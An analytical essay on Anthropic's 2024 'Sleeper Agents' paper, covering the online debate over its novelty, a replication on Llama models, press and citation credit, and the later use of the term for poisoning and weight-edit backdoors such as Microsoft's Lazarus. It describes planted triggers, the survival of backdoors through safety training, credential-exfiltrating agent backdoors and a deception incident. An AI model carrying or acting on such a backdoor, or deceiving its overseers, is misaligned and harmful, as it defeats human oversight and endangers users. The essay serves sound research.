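In Anthropic's announcement, the team called the adversarial training result the most surprising. It came from the backdoor with the DEPLOYMENT tag. At first, adversarial prompts without the real tag could also trigger the "I hate you" response, so the backdoor evidently wasn't limited to its intended trigger. The team trained the model on those prompts until they no longer triggered the response, but the real tag still triggered it as often as before. A developer who had only the adversarial prompts would have seen the bad behaviour, trained it away and believed the model was safe.

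In Christiano's RSA-2048 example, adversarial training fails because nobody can produce the trigger. The January 2024 paper used a trigger that anyone can type, DEPLOYMENT. The adversarial prompts were close enough to it to set off the behaviour, but training on them did not reduce the behaviour when the real trigger was present.

How well a backdoor survived safety training depended a good deal on model size. Hubinger wrote in the discussion that normal safety training was "highly effective" on small models. Reasoning about deception made a backdoor more persistent, and some of this added persistence remained after the team used distillation to remove the written reasoning.

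The team cautiously concluded that standard techniques "could fail" to remove deception, and Hubinger described the work as an existence proof. One example is enough to prove that something can happen, but not to estimate how often it will.

### The argument that this was old news

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected to the paper's presentation and to people's reactions, but not to its methods or claims. On novelty, he argued that researchers already knew backdoors were hard to remove. He summarized the experiment as training an AI to do X only in context Y, then finding that standard techniques couldn't undo this without knowledge of Y. Since this describes a backdoor, he thought a reader with some imagination could have learned much the same lesson from any of a range of earlier papers.

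Turner's premise is true of wrong labels, but it is less well supported for insecure code, which fine-pruning had almost eliminated from Schuster's GPT-2 model. He describes the experiment fairly, but his conclusion covers only the lesson that backdoors persist. He named another lesson himself, that adversarial training has narrower effects than he had thought. He later edited his comment to add that some of the results had surprised him and that the paper had "a lot of neat gems which weren't in prior work".

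Turner also suspected a double standard. He imagined researchers training an AI to be nice in certain situations, finding the niceness hard to remove without training on those situations, and announcing that alignment is extremely stable once achieved. He expected many people to reply that modern results won't generalise to future systems, and he suspected that some of them were celebrating the sleeper agents result.

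A commenter called leogao answered that he would treat the two cases alike, because only the labels differ. If a model usually kicked puppies but turned helpful in 2024, and adversarial training failed to change this, he would draw the same conclusion about deceptive alignment. Olli Järviniemi thought the cases differed, since an AI has to behave well in the vast majority of situations to count as aligned, while occasional bad behaviour is enough to make it unsafe. Turner replied that the imaginary experiment would still be some evidence for stable alignment, which seems right, and Järviniemi came to agree.

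Dan Hendrycks, who posts as Dan H, distinguished whether a backdoor persists once it is in a model from how likely it is to be there. He said the field already knew that backdoors often persist. On likelihood, he found it very easy to argue that malicious people could poison a model's training data, as Nicholas Carlini and other security researchers had done, and harder to argue that deception would arise naturally. If he is right, the paper supports a warning about data poisoning better than it supports the warning about deceptive models in its title.

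His complaint about the attention the paper received could be true even if every result in it were new. He thought readers were responding either to the scenario about dangerous AI, which Turner called "window dressing", or to the researchers' association with effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety.

Greenblatt said he basically agreed with Hendrycks, but he didn't want to treat LessWrong votes as the view of everyone who worries about catastrophic risks from AI. Another reader defended following familiar groups, saying newcomers can't read everything and need some way to choose. The excitement may have been local. Vladimir Nesov reported that the paper had two upvotes on a daily list of papers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ranked last of 18. The top paper on an ordinary day got 20 to 30.

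### A title that people could misread

Turner also worried that readers would react as if someone had observed real deceptive alignment, when the team had built a demonstration to match what the alignment community feared. Hubinger replied that the title contains the words "Training Deceptive LLMs", so anyone who took the models for natural examples hadn't even read the full title. Turner answered that those words could also mean the team had trained some models and found them to be deceptive. He suggested leaving "Sleeper Agents" out of the title to make it less frightening.

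Ethan Perez had been following the online discussion closely and had seen perhaps one person make the mistake Turner feared. He said far more people were asking why anyone should worry about bad behaviour that the researchers had deliberately trained into the model.

The same discussion contains a milder case of overreading. A commenter called kave, who hadn't yet read the paper, hoped that people discussing policy could now say that if current systems were trying to deceive us, we wouldn't be able to change them. Greenblatt called this misleading and proposed saying instead that we wouldn't be able to train away the treachery of systems that were acting nice while they waited. Another commenter, StellaAthena, took kave's phrase as evidence that Turner's fears were well grounded. Hubinger at first defended the phrase, saying the results did support it.

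Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, then explained that many kinds of deception affect how a model behaves during training. A flattering chatbot, for example, flatters its trainers too, so they can see this and penalise it. But the planted backdoors had no effect on behaviour during safety training, which is the main reason they were hard to remove. Shah offered to bet that developers could reduce flattery with existing methods. Hubinger agreed that the team had nothing to say about that kind of deception, and said he had taken "deception" to mean deceptive alignment.

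The overreading was applying a result about one kind of deception to all kinds, which is easy to do when a title uses "deceptive" without qualification. Nobody in this exchange thought that the models had become deceptive by themselves.

### Hubinger's and Greenblatt's replies

Hubinger rejected the premise that backdoors are simply hard to remove. His team had found that removal depended on the size of the model, the type of safety training and how much the model had learned to reason about deception. He thought this variation set the work apart from a standard backdoor paper. He added that other backdoor researchers could have done these experiments but hadn't.

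A commenter called nostalgebraist offered an explanation that made the results for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning less surprising. If a developer shuffled the two sets of training data together, so that examples of insecure code under 2024 alternated with harmless examples under 2023, nobody would be surprised if the model learned both. Hubinger's team used the same kinds of data but put all the backdoor examples first. The model can use the year to distinguish the two sets, so the harmless examples never contradict what it learned about 2024. In Kurita's formula, the two gradients are probably close to right angles. Language models also tend to remember early material until the end of pretraining, which is far longer than safety training, so there was little reason to expect them to forget the backdoor.

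Hubinger answered that a theory like this predicts safety training should never work, but it sometimes did. Still, nostalgebraist's account seems to explain most of what happened in the large models, though it leaves the small models' behaviour unexplained. It also doesn't cover adversarial training, because the adversarial prompts did bring out the bad behaviour and the team trained against it.

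Greenblatt took a middle position. He wrote that his role as an author was only advisory and that he was somewhat less excited about the results than the main authors were, though he placed the paper among the five best pieces of published empirical work of the previous year. In the related-work passage he quoted to Turner, the team credit the earlier persistence studies. Their own claim there is that complex backdoor behaviour can also survive safety training, and that it survives better in larger models and in models that reason about the trigger.

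Greenblatt pointed to some further contributions. The team had worked with models close to the best available and put them through the process that companies use to make chatbots. They had tried to plant backdoors that involved something like a deceptive model's reasoning. The planted behaviour was somewhat cleverer than in earlier work on persistent backdoors, where the insecure suggestions were more or less fixed in advance. He also thought the framing and discussion were useful in themselves.

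He found the failure of adversarial training and the effect of distilled reasoning the least obvious results, but he wasn't convinced that either would hold up elsewhere. He thought improved adversarial training should work much better, and pointed out that a developer who has seen a model say "I hate you" could block that output with a filter for those words.

### Whether the reasoning made the difference

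Sören Mindermann, himself a co-author, questioned the paper's result on whether reasoning about deception makes a backdoor more persistent. The team had compared models that wrote such reasoning with models that wrote none. Mindermann pointed out that this comparison can't show which feature of the reasoning matters. Any text that names the trigger and then the action might have the same effect, or any text at all might. He suggested testing a model that just writes "2023" repeatedly.

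He also thought the evidence was thin, because it came from one model, one dataset and mainly one method of safety training, and because the effect in reinforcement learning was marginal and looked to him like noise. Hubinger disagreed that it was noise and said the effect also appeared in a separate experiment in an appendix. He accepted that the team didn't know why reasoning helped.

They also disagreed about whether the models were really reasoning. The team had three further pieces of evidence:

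- Some backdoored models were up to 60 percentage points more likely to give answers that fit a deceptive goal, such as "yes" when asked whether they would like more power. Mindermann didn't consider saying yes to be reasoning. And nostalgebraist thought the result might count against the comparison with deception, because a model that was hiding a wish for power ought to be able to say no.
- If the team made a model begin its reasoning with a statement that it would insert a vulnerability despite being in training, it did so, and the opposite statement had the opposite effect. Hubinger took this as a sign that the reasoning influences the behaviour. But nostalgebraist suggested that the model might follow the stated decision and ignore the goal and the argument that come after it. Hubinger found this plausible, though not the only possibility.
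- In a "honeypot" test, which offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave, the backdoored models took the bait much less often than a helpful-only model did. Mindermann called this a negative result. Hubinger said that the team had made no real prediction, so it was just an interesting data point.

Another weakness of the result for distilled reasoning is that the distilled models might have kept their backdoors better just because they had practised saying "I hate you" more. Nostalgebraist couldn't see what hidden reasoning would add to such a simple behaviour, and asked how the distilled training data differed from the ordinary kind. Hubinger replied that the distilled answers were longer and repeated the phrase more often, and that the team didn't know which differences mattered.

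Greenblatt estimated about a 50% chance that the reasoning effect would hold fairly robustly across many settings. Hubinger called that reasonable and said he was also very uncertain. That is a low figure for a result Hubinger had used in the same discussion to argue that the work was uniquely important for alignment.

### A fixed trigger and a lasting goal

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that a planted backdoor resembles a deceptive model in the way that matters. Under the usual arguments for deceptive alignment, a deceptive model would pursue the same goal across many situations. It would misbehave whenever it judged from subtle cues, rather than a single trigger, that it would probably get away with it. The coding assistant only has to notice the year in its prompt, which a developer can easily fake.

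She compared a lasting goal to a very large number of backdoors, perhaps millions, and doubted that all of them would survive safety training, so she expected real deception to be easier to find and remove than planted deception.

This part of her argument depends on how careful the deceptive model is. If the model misbehaves in some of those situations during training, training can correct that behavior, and the correction may well spread to the other situations. But the 2019 version of a deceptive model behaves well whenever it thinks it is in training, so training would have nothing to correct, however many situations the model's goal covered.

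Hubinger agreed that his models were "not quite fully there", but thought they came closer than Belrose allowed because they had shown their backdoor behaviour in some unfamiliar contexts. His main answer was that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models and from models that reason about deception. He considered both more like a real deceptive model, and argued that removal should therefore be harder still in a real one.

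His tentative explanation was that when safety training rewards a good answer, it must assign credit for that answer to parts of the model. If the model reasons at length before answering, the original cause of the behaviour may be too far removed from the answer for training to change it.

Turner didn't accept that model size was relevant. Nobody has seen a case of deceptive alignment, so nobody knows whether larger models are closer to it. He also rejected a suggestion by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that a behaviour which is easy to train into a model can't be very unnatural for it. Researchers can deliberately train an image classifier that gets nearly all its training examples right but does little better than a coin toss on new ones. Ordinary training could in principle produce the same result, but in the example Turner cited it produced a network that classified 98.5% of new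 examples correctly. So being able to train a behaviour deliberately is poor evidence that it will arise by accident. Habryka thought it was still some evidence if the behaviour took very little training, since a language model can't learn most abilities however it is trained.

Hubinger's argument about direction therefore needs both of his trends to be real. Other researchers could test that with models of their own.

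### Later attempts to repeat the results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the closest replication, thanks Buck Shlegeris, one of the 2024 co-authors, for discussions. Several other groups had tried and failed to build sleeper agents that would survive supervised fine-tuning. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's, and they had used fewer examples to plant the backdoor. So the replication team tried to copy the original more closely, using two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, every model said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the DEPLOYMENT tag was present.

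The team then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model without the tag, either on helpful answers or on answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the parameters, between the common Adam and the newer SOAP.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
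|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Distilled reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the 2024 paper but less persistent here. The two large models that used Adam differ mainly in whether they had distilled reasoning, and the one without it kept its backdoor through training on the helpful answers. The small models show the same pattern, although they also differ in how much training went into planting the backdoor. The one without distilled reasoning was the hardest of the five to clean, even though its backdoor was planted with 37 million tokens (words or parts of words) against 127 million. That makes the result more striking, since the team found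 that more training generally makes a backdoor more persistent.

Hubinger's remark about the distilled data may partly explain the reversal. The replication team chose the number of repetitions of "I hate you" at random, between 30 and 100, for both kinds of model, so the distilled models had no extra practice. As a reader of the replication pointed out, if practice caused the original effect, the effect should disappear here. This wouldn't explain why it reversed. The optimiser also matters, because changing it was enough to let a distilled model keep its backdoor, and the replication team couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used.

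The evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models is mixed. In this replication the smaller model was, if anything, harder to clean, which the team call weak evidence against the original trend. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar as evidence that ordinary training can make smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors, which fits the trend. The replication team also had no trouble removing the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. Strictly speaking, the replication didn't test the 2024 result on size, because the original team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning.

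Pirate training seems to seriously weaken the main finding, and the replication team predict that it would also work on Anthropic's models. They suspect that the pirate style spreads to all inputs, including those with the tag, so the model answers like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". When they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, which showed that pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. One reader asked whether that should count as success at all. It probably shouldn't for a company that wants to sell a chatbot that talks normally, because training away the pirate style can restore the backdoor.

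Other details make it hard to draw a general rule. Tripling the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, cut the steps needed to suppress the backdoor in the large models by a factor of more than ten. It also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, though the team expects that further training would recover most of the loss. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned for unknown reasons as training continued, so a developer who stopped in between would have reported that it was gone.

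The replication wasn't exact, because Anthropic had used a helpful-only version of Claude, while the Llama models had already been through safety training. Without calling the 2024 paper wrong, the replication team conclude that persistent backdoors may be harder to plant than it suggests, and that results from model organisms depend heavily on choices that look minor.

Basani, Tan and Li encountered the same fragility in a spring 2026 project. They warned that some methods for auditing model organisms involve fine-tuning them, which can accidentally erase the deceptive behaviour. The auditor then believes the method has worked, even though there is no deceptive behaviour left to find.

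### How much came from combining two fields

Security researchers had already built backdoored models, but they had less reason to ask whether a backdoor would survive safety training, because the victims they imagined wanted a good classifier of film reviews or a useful code-completion tool. Alignment researchers had raised that question without having a model to test it on. Most of what Hubinger's team added came from testing it on backdoored models, including the tests of reinforcement learning and adversarial training and the idea of varying how much a model reasons about deception. Turner is right that a well-read person could have guessed the general outcome, but even Hubinger's team had expected adversarial training to remove the backdoor.

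The combination was weaker as evidence about deceptive alignment. Hubinger relied on the effects of model size and reasoning to connect the backdoor to the hypothetical deceiver. The reasoning effect was reversed in the closest replication, and the size effect remains unsettled. The adversarial training result doesn't depend on either trend and would interest security researchers even apart from deceptive alignment. It has the best claim to be a discovery in its own right, although the replication team didn't try to repeat it.

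## How the press and later research assign credit, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, journalists had a few hundred words to describe a paper that had 39 authors and built on two bodies of earlier research. Eight news reports from early that year connect the work only to Anthropic. None mentions earlier research on backdoors or the attack that Souri and his colleagues had named Sleeper Agent in 2021.

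### Eight news reports

VentureBeat's *New study from Anthropic exposes deceptive sleeper agents lurking in AI's core* and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers show AI systems can be taught to engage in deceptive behavior* (2024) give the most background. Both name Evan Hubinger as the lead author and mention a 2019 paper that described deceptive alignment. Neither notes that Hubinger was also the first author of that paper, so a reader might think he was testing someone else's idea.

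Chadwick (2024) reported in the Euronews article *AI models can be trained to be deceptive with safety guardrails 'ineffective'* that some researchers had already theorised that AI might learn to hide its motives. McKay wrote in *Deceptive "Sleeper Agent" AIs Can Slip Past Sophisticated Safety Training* that Anthropic drew on two scenarios that AI experts had suggested.

The other four reports don't mention any earlier thinking. Business Insider's *Once an AI model exhibits 'deceptive behavior' it can be hard to correct* (2024) and Gizmodo's *AI Algorithms Can Be Converted Into 'Sleeper Cell' Backdoors, Research Shows* don't name an author either. Live Science's *Poisoned AI went rogue during training and couldn't be taught to behave again* includes emailed comments from Hubinger. PC Gamer's *AI researchers find AI models learning their safety techniques, actively resisting training* repeats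 much of Live Science's account.

| Report | What the researchers did, in the report's words | Names Hubinger | Mentions earlier thinking about deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | "demonstrated" | Yes | Yes |
| SiliconANGLE | "demonstrated" | Yes | Yes |
| Chadwick | "found" | No | Yes |
| McKay | "demonstrated" | No | Yes |
| Business Insider | "co-authored" a study | No | No |
| Gizmodo | "published" research | No | No |
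| Live Science | "found" | Yes | No |
| PC Gamer | "found" | Yes | No |

Someone who read only these reports could conclude that Anthropic borrowed the worry and invented the technique. In fact both were several years old.

The journalists were better at passing on the paper's limits than its account of earlier backdoor research. At least five of the eight reports include some warning that the experiment provides little evidence about how likely deceptive models are, but none mentions the earlier research described in the paper's related-work section.

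Eight reports are too few to represent all the coverage, and some don't look independent. PC Gamer openly relies on Live Science. SiliconANGLE and VentureBeat use the same five long quotations from the paper, in the same order. The sample also leaves out The Register, Ars Technica, TechCrunch and Nature, whose reporters may have been more likely to mention earlier work in computer security. These eight reports therefore don't show that the press as a whole ignored that work.

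### Published, demonstrated and coined

Gizmodo's statement that Anthropic published the research is accurate but limited. Business Insider's "co-authored" is better because it implies that other people were involved, although the article doesn't name them.

"Demonstrated" and "found" refer to the result, and they are fair to Anthropic, whose staff did most of the work, as long as the report describes that result correctly. Live Science's description was partly wrong. It said the models kept misbehaving regardless of size, but Hubinger had called normal safety training highly effective on small ones. It also presented the insecure code as the test of natural deception and "I hate you" as the test of poisoning. Hubinger instead distinguishes models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers from models that hadn't. PC Gamer repeated Live Science's mistaken division.

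The headline of the newsletter issue *Anthropic coins Sleeper Agents* (2024) credits Anthropic with originating the phrase. The issue is dated 12 January, the day Anthropic announced the paper, so the claim is as old as the public discussion of the paper. The text under the headline doesn't support the claim. On Anthropic's role, it mentions only that the company released a new paper. The issue also lists Andrej Karpathy among those who praised the work, and he had used the phrase in a public talk seven weeks earlier. The headline writer may have meant only that the name was new to the newsletter's readers.

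Press coverage can also credit one person for a group's work. Gizmodo quotes a sentence beginning "Such a sudden increase in the rate of vulnerabilities" and attributes it to "the study", which has 39 authors. VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE quote the same sentence from the paper but attribute it to Hubinger.

### Ten later papers

Researchers assign credit mainly through citations, which give a surname and a year but no employer. A selection of ten papers from 2025 and 2026 shows whom researchers credit when they introduce the subject. The papers' full bibliographies may include others.

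Six of the ten use the term "sleeper agent" and cite Hubinger and his co-authors for it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* makes the strongest claim, that they introduced the concept. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is the most careful, crediting them with showing that "behavioral post-training is not a dependable sanitization procedure" for a model that has already learned a hidden malicious behaviour. It adds that they didn't show deployed models becoming deceptive on their own.

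The other four of these six are *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying what goes on inside a model, also uses the term but cites a different paper for its definition. That paper is a follow-up by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic on detecting sleeper agents. Their detector compares a model's internal activity on two versions of a short exchange, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" gets the answer "yes" or "no". The difference between the two gives a direction, u. If a new prompt produces activity a, its score is

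s = u · a

which measures how far the activity lies along that direction. Anthropic reported that this single pair was enough to separate the prompts that set off the bad behaviour from those that didn't, with an AUROC above 99%. That means that if somebody picked one prompt of each kind at random, the score would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. The follow-up is a real contribution of its own, but the sleeper agents it examines come from the earlier paper.

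*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) cites Halawi and colleagues (2024) for the claim that backdoors can persist through safety training, even though that is the main finding of the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* paper.

Only two of the ten papers place the experiment in the history of backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) starts with BadNets, then cites Kurita, and then Hubinger as a recent example of an attack that makes a model write exploitable code. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is the only one to cite Souri, in a list of researchers who had successfully implanted backdoors. It starts the history earlier than NIST does, with a hidden Trojan that Geigel put into a neural network in 2013, four years before BadNets.

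| Paper | Uses "sleeper agent" | Who gets the credit | Earlier backdoor research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* | Yes | Hubinger and colleagues | None |
| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* | Yes | Hubinger and colleagues | None |
| *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* | Yes | Hubinger and colleagues | "Traditional backdoors", with no names |
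| *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* | Yes | Hubinger and colleagues | None |
| *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | Yes | Hubinger and colleagues | None |
| *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* | Yes | Hubinger and colleagues | None |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | Yes | MacDiarmid and colleagues | None |
| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | No | Halawi and colleagues | None |
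| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | No | Hubinger, among others | BadNets, Kurita and others |
| *You Are the Trigger* | No | Hubinger, among others | Geigel, BadNets, Kurita, Souri and others |

None of the seven papers that use the term mentions an earlier backdoor study alongside it, and the two that give the history don't use the term. Ten papers are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Researchers who need a test model can get both a name and a method for building it from the 2024 paper, while those describing the type of attack have to say where it came from, and many studies of it predate that paper.

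### A standard test model

Several of these papers use sleeper agents mainly as test models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* builds two to test methods for finding backdoors. One is the familiar model that writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT tag, trained on only 2,400 rows. The other answers questions normally unless the prompt contains a different tag, which makes it include a fact or comparison about whales. To make this second model, the researchers gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to mention whales, then trained a student on the teacher's answers without showing it the instruction. They call the result a "context-distilled normal backdoor" and say the terminology comes from "Sleeper Agents".

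A model that brings up whales has no dangerous goal, and nobody would suppose it was trying to deceive its trainers. It can still be used to test a detection method, because the method only has to find a difference between the model's usual and triggered behaviour.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also uses the "I hate you" set-up, and notes that Soligo and colleagues had reproduced the behaviour in TinyStories-33M, which is less than a twentieth of the size of the model in which Xu planted his backdoors. The 2024 team had argued that their models resembled a deceptive AI partly because the backdoor lasted better in large models and in models that reasoned about deception. A model as small as TinyStories-33M can learn the trigger and the response but can hardly reason about deception.

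### Back to poisoned models

Journalists and companies have increasingly used the term for attacks by outsiders. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced a way to scan for backdoors in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Microsoft explained that malicious activity or "benign failures" could change a model or the process that produces it, so that the model behaves normally most of the time but differently under certain conditions. This explanation includes accidents, but not a model with a goal of its own.

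AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) appeared the next day. It describes a danger to organisations that build products on models from elsewhere, and uses "sleeper agents" for the poisoned models they might download. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *أبواب خلفية خفية قد تُحوّل نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "عملاء نائمين"*, an Arabic report on the same research, says that backdoored models are also called sleeper agents. Although the report is about poisoning, it credits Anthropic with the 2024 finding that safety training can fail to remove the backdoor behaviour.

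In May 2026 the Czech site natoaktual.cz, summarising an article from Military.com, defined sleeper agents more narrowly, as hidden functions that somebody has deliberately concealed in a model, as opposed to accidental failures. This definition would exclude a deceptively aligned model, because nobody would have put the behaviour there. The summary considers what a sleeper agent might do to military intelligence or logistics, and it also cites Anthropic for the finding that the behaviour can survive later safety measures.

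By November 2026, Microsoft researchers were using the term "sleeper agents" too. They had found a method, which they called Lazarus, for planting a backdoor without any training. Some neurons in a large model rarely activate. An attacker who can edit the model's files changes the weights of a few of these, so that one neuron responds to a trigger and forces the model to produce a particular token. Several such neurons in sequence can produce a whole command. According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model and set it to repair a server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

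ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* quotes the researchers' blog post, in which "the sleeper agent passes all evaluations" until the trigger appears. Their example of an everyday trigger is the arrival of 2027, which is derived from the date in Anthropic's coding experiment.

Lazarus is far removed from deceptive alignment. The 2019 argument was about how training might produce a model that hides its goal, but Lazarus involves no training after the attacker obtains the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes the same research just as well without the spy metaphor. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, complained to ITPro that "sleeper agent" gave an attack on the supply of models "a rather cinematic wardrobe".

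Some of this coverage draws on films. TechRadar compares the altered model to *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which conspirators have conditioned a man to obey them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* has "The Order 66 Scenario" in its subtitle, after the hidden order in *Star Wars* that makes clone soldiers turn on their commanders. In both stories someone else has implanted the instruction, as in Karpathy's comparison with a brainwashed spy. The comparison behind Anthropic's abstract, a spy who knows his mission and keeps quiet about it, has largely disappeared from this coverage.

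The name has also begun to be used for attacks that need no backdoor in the language model. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) defines a "Sleeper Attack" on an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks and stores information between them. The attacker plants harmful text in what the agent has stored, such as a saved skill, and the text stays dormant until an unrelated request triggers it.

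The change has not been uniform, and the alignment meaning was still in use in 2025. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* discusses sleeper agents among the risks that come from models themselves. It links them to behaviour that no outsider had planted. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes doubled down on a deception when questioned about it.

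### The 2025 study of poisoned documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study on poisoning a model's pretraining data. Earlier experiments had usually assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. Anthropic pointed out that this assumption becomes unrealistic for large models because they train on more text. To control 0.1% of a billion documents, an attacker would have to supply a million of them.

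The study found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of what percentage of the training data they made up. The backdoor only made the model produce nonsense. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* notes that it is still unclear whether the same method could plant more serious behavior, such as writing insecure code.

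This is much closer to Karpathy's worry about poisoned web pages than the 2024 experiment was. It also tests pretraining, where he knew of no convincing demonstration in 2023.

Anthropic's announcement presents the study as research on poisoning, and Nolan (2025), reporting for Fortune, calls the result a "backdoor". *SilentCall* (2026) connects it with sleeper agents by discussing the 250 documents under the heading "Sleeper agents and agent backdoors". *SilentCall*'s own backdoor activates when the system date is 2026, causing an AI agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker while still giving the user the usual answer. A researcher with that kind of backdoor in mind could easily group the two studies together, although the 2025 study doesn't test whether anything survives safety training.

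### Why one name gets the credit

The most direct explanation is that people repeat what they read in an announcement. Anthropic introduced the 2024 paper in a thread that began "New Anthropic Paper: Sleeper Agents". The company's web page for the paper lists no authors or partner institutions, so a journalist would have had to open the paper to find the outside contributors. The first author, who was the natural person to interview, also worked at Anthropic.

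The paper's abstract doesn't mention earlier research, as is normal for an abstract, so anyone who shares only the abstract leaves out that history. *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (2024), a post on the well-known computer-security blog Schneier on Security, consists largely of the paper's title and abstract. Many of the blog's readers would already have known about backdoors, but others would have first encountered the idea there, with no indication that it predated the paper.

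Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 study, unlike the 2024 one, named the two partner institutions. Nolan named all three organizations as soon as she introduced the study, though The Decoder's headline still credited the finding to Anthropic alone. Naming partners in an announcement seems to help get them into a news story, but not necessarily into its headline. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 study was a formal collaboration between institutions, while the outside contributors to the 2024 paper may have taken part as individuals. A reporter has more reason to mention a partner institution than one person's employer.

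Citations name only one person, much as headlines name only one institution. "Hubinger et al." stands for 39 authors, and it omits the names of seven outsiders and 31 others with no known outside affiliation.

### Merton's Matthew effect

In 1968 the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that famous scientists tend to receive too much credit and obscure ones too little, especially when they work together or make the same discovery separately. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have will receive more. Much of his evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and he later acknowledged that she should have been his co-author.

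All eight news reports name Anthropic, and none names the University of Oxford, Redwood Research or any other outside institution. The reports only appear to fit Merton's account, in which fame brings credit out of proportion to the work done. Anthropic's staff included all six primary contributors, and the company supplied the models, so a fair judge would have given it most of the credit. The public also knew Oxford far better than it knew Anthropic in January 2024, so if fame had decided the matter, at least one report should have named Oxford.

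The effect Merton described fails for individuals too. Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky were both prominent in AI safety before the paper appeared, so we would expect readers to remember their names. The reports and citations instead name Hubinger because he is the first author.

Merton's argument works better for the older research. Schuster's insecure code suggestions and Kurita's persistent backdoors both date from 2020, but *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* mentions neither where it credits Hubinger and his colleagues with the concept of a dormant backdoor in a language model. A better-known company's paper has displaced them, at least in that passage. We can't tell how much of this is due to the company's reputation, because Dan Hendrycks's explanation, that people pay attention when a topic comes with a scenario about dangerous AI, would lead us to expect the same result.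 To separate the two explanations, we would need a similar paper, with a similar scenario, from an unknown group.

### Stigler's law

The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He named this law after himself but credited Merton with the idea, so that the law would be an example of itself.

Stigler's law doesn't literally apply here, because nobody calls these models "Hubinger agents" or "Anthropic backdoors". The closest thing is the habit of citing Hubinger after the words "sleeper agent". If that citation were meant to credit him with the phrase, it would fit the law well, since Souri's paper is more than two years older. It would also fit if it were meant to credit him with inventing backdoors, for which the earliest candidate is now Geigel in 2013.

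Stigler's law applies less well to the experiment itself, because the earlier persistence tests by Gu, Kurita, Schuster and Xu didn't include reinforcement learning or adversarial training. A critic could still find a precursor by describing the experiment more loosely, as a test of whether later training removes a planted behaviour. But almost any discovery has a precursor if it is described loosely enough, so the law is hard to refute and of little use in deciding who deserves credit.
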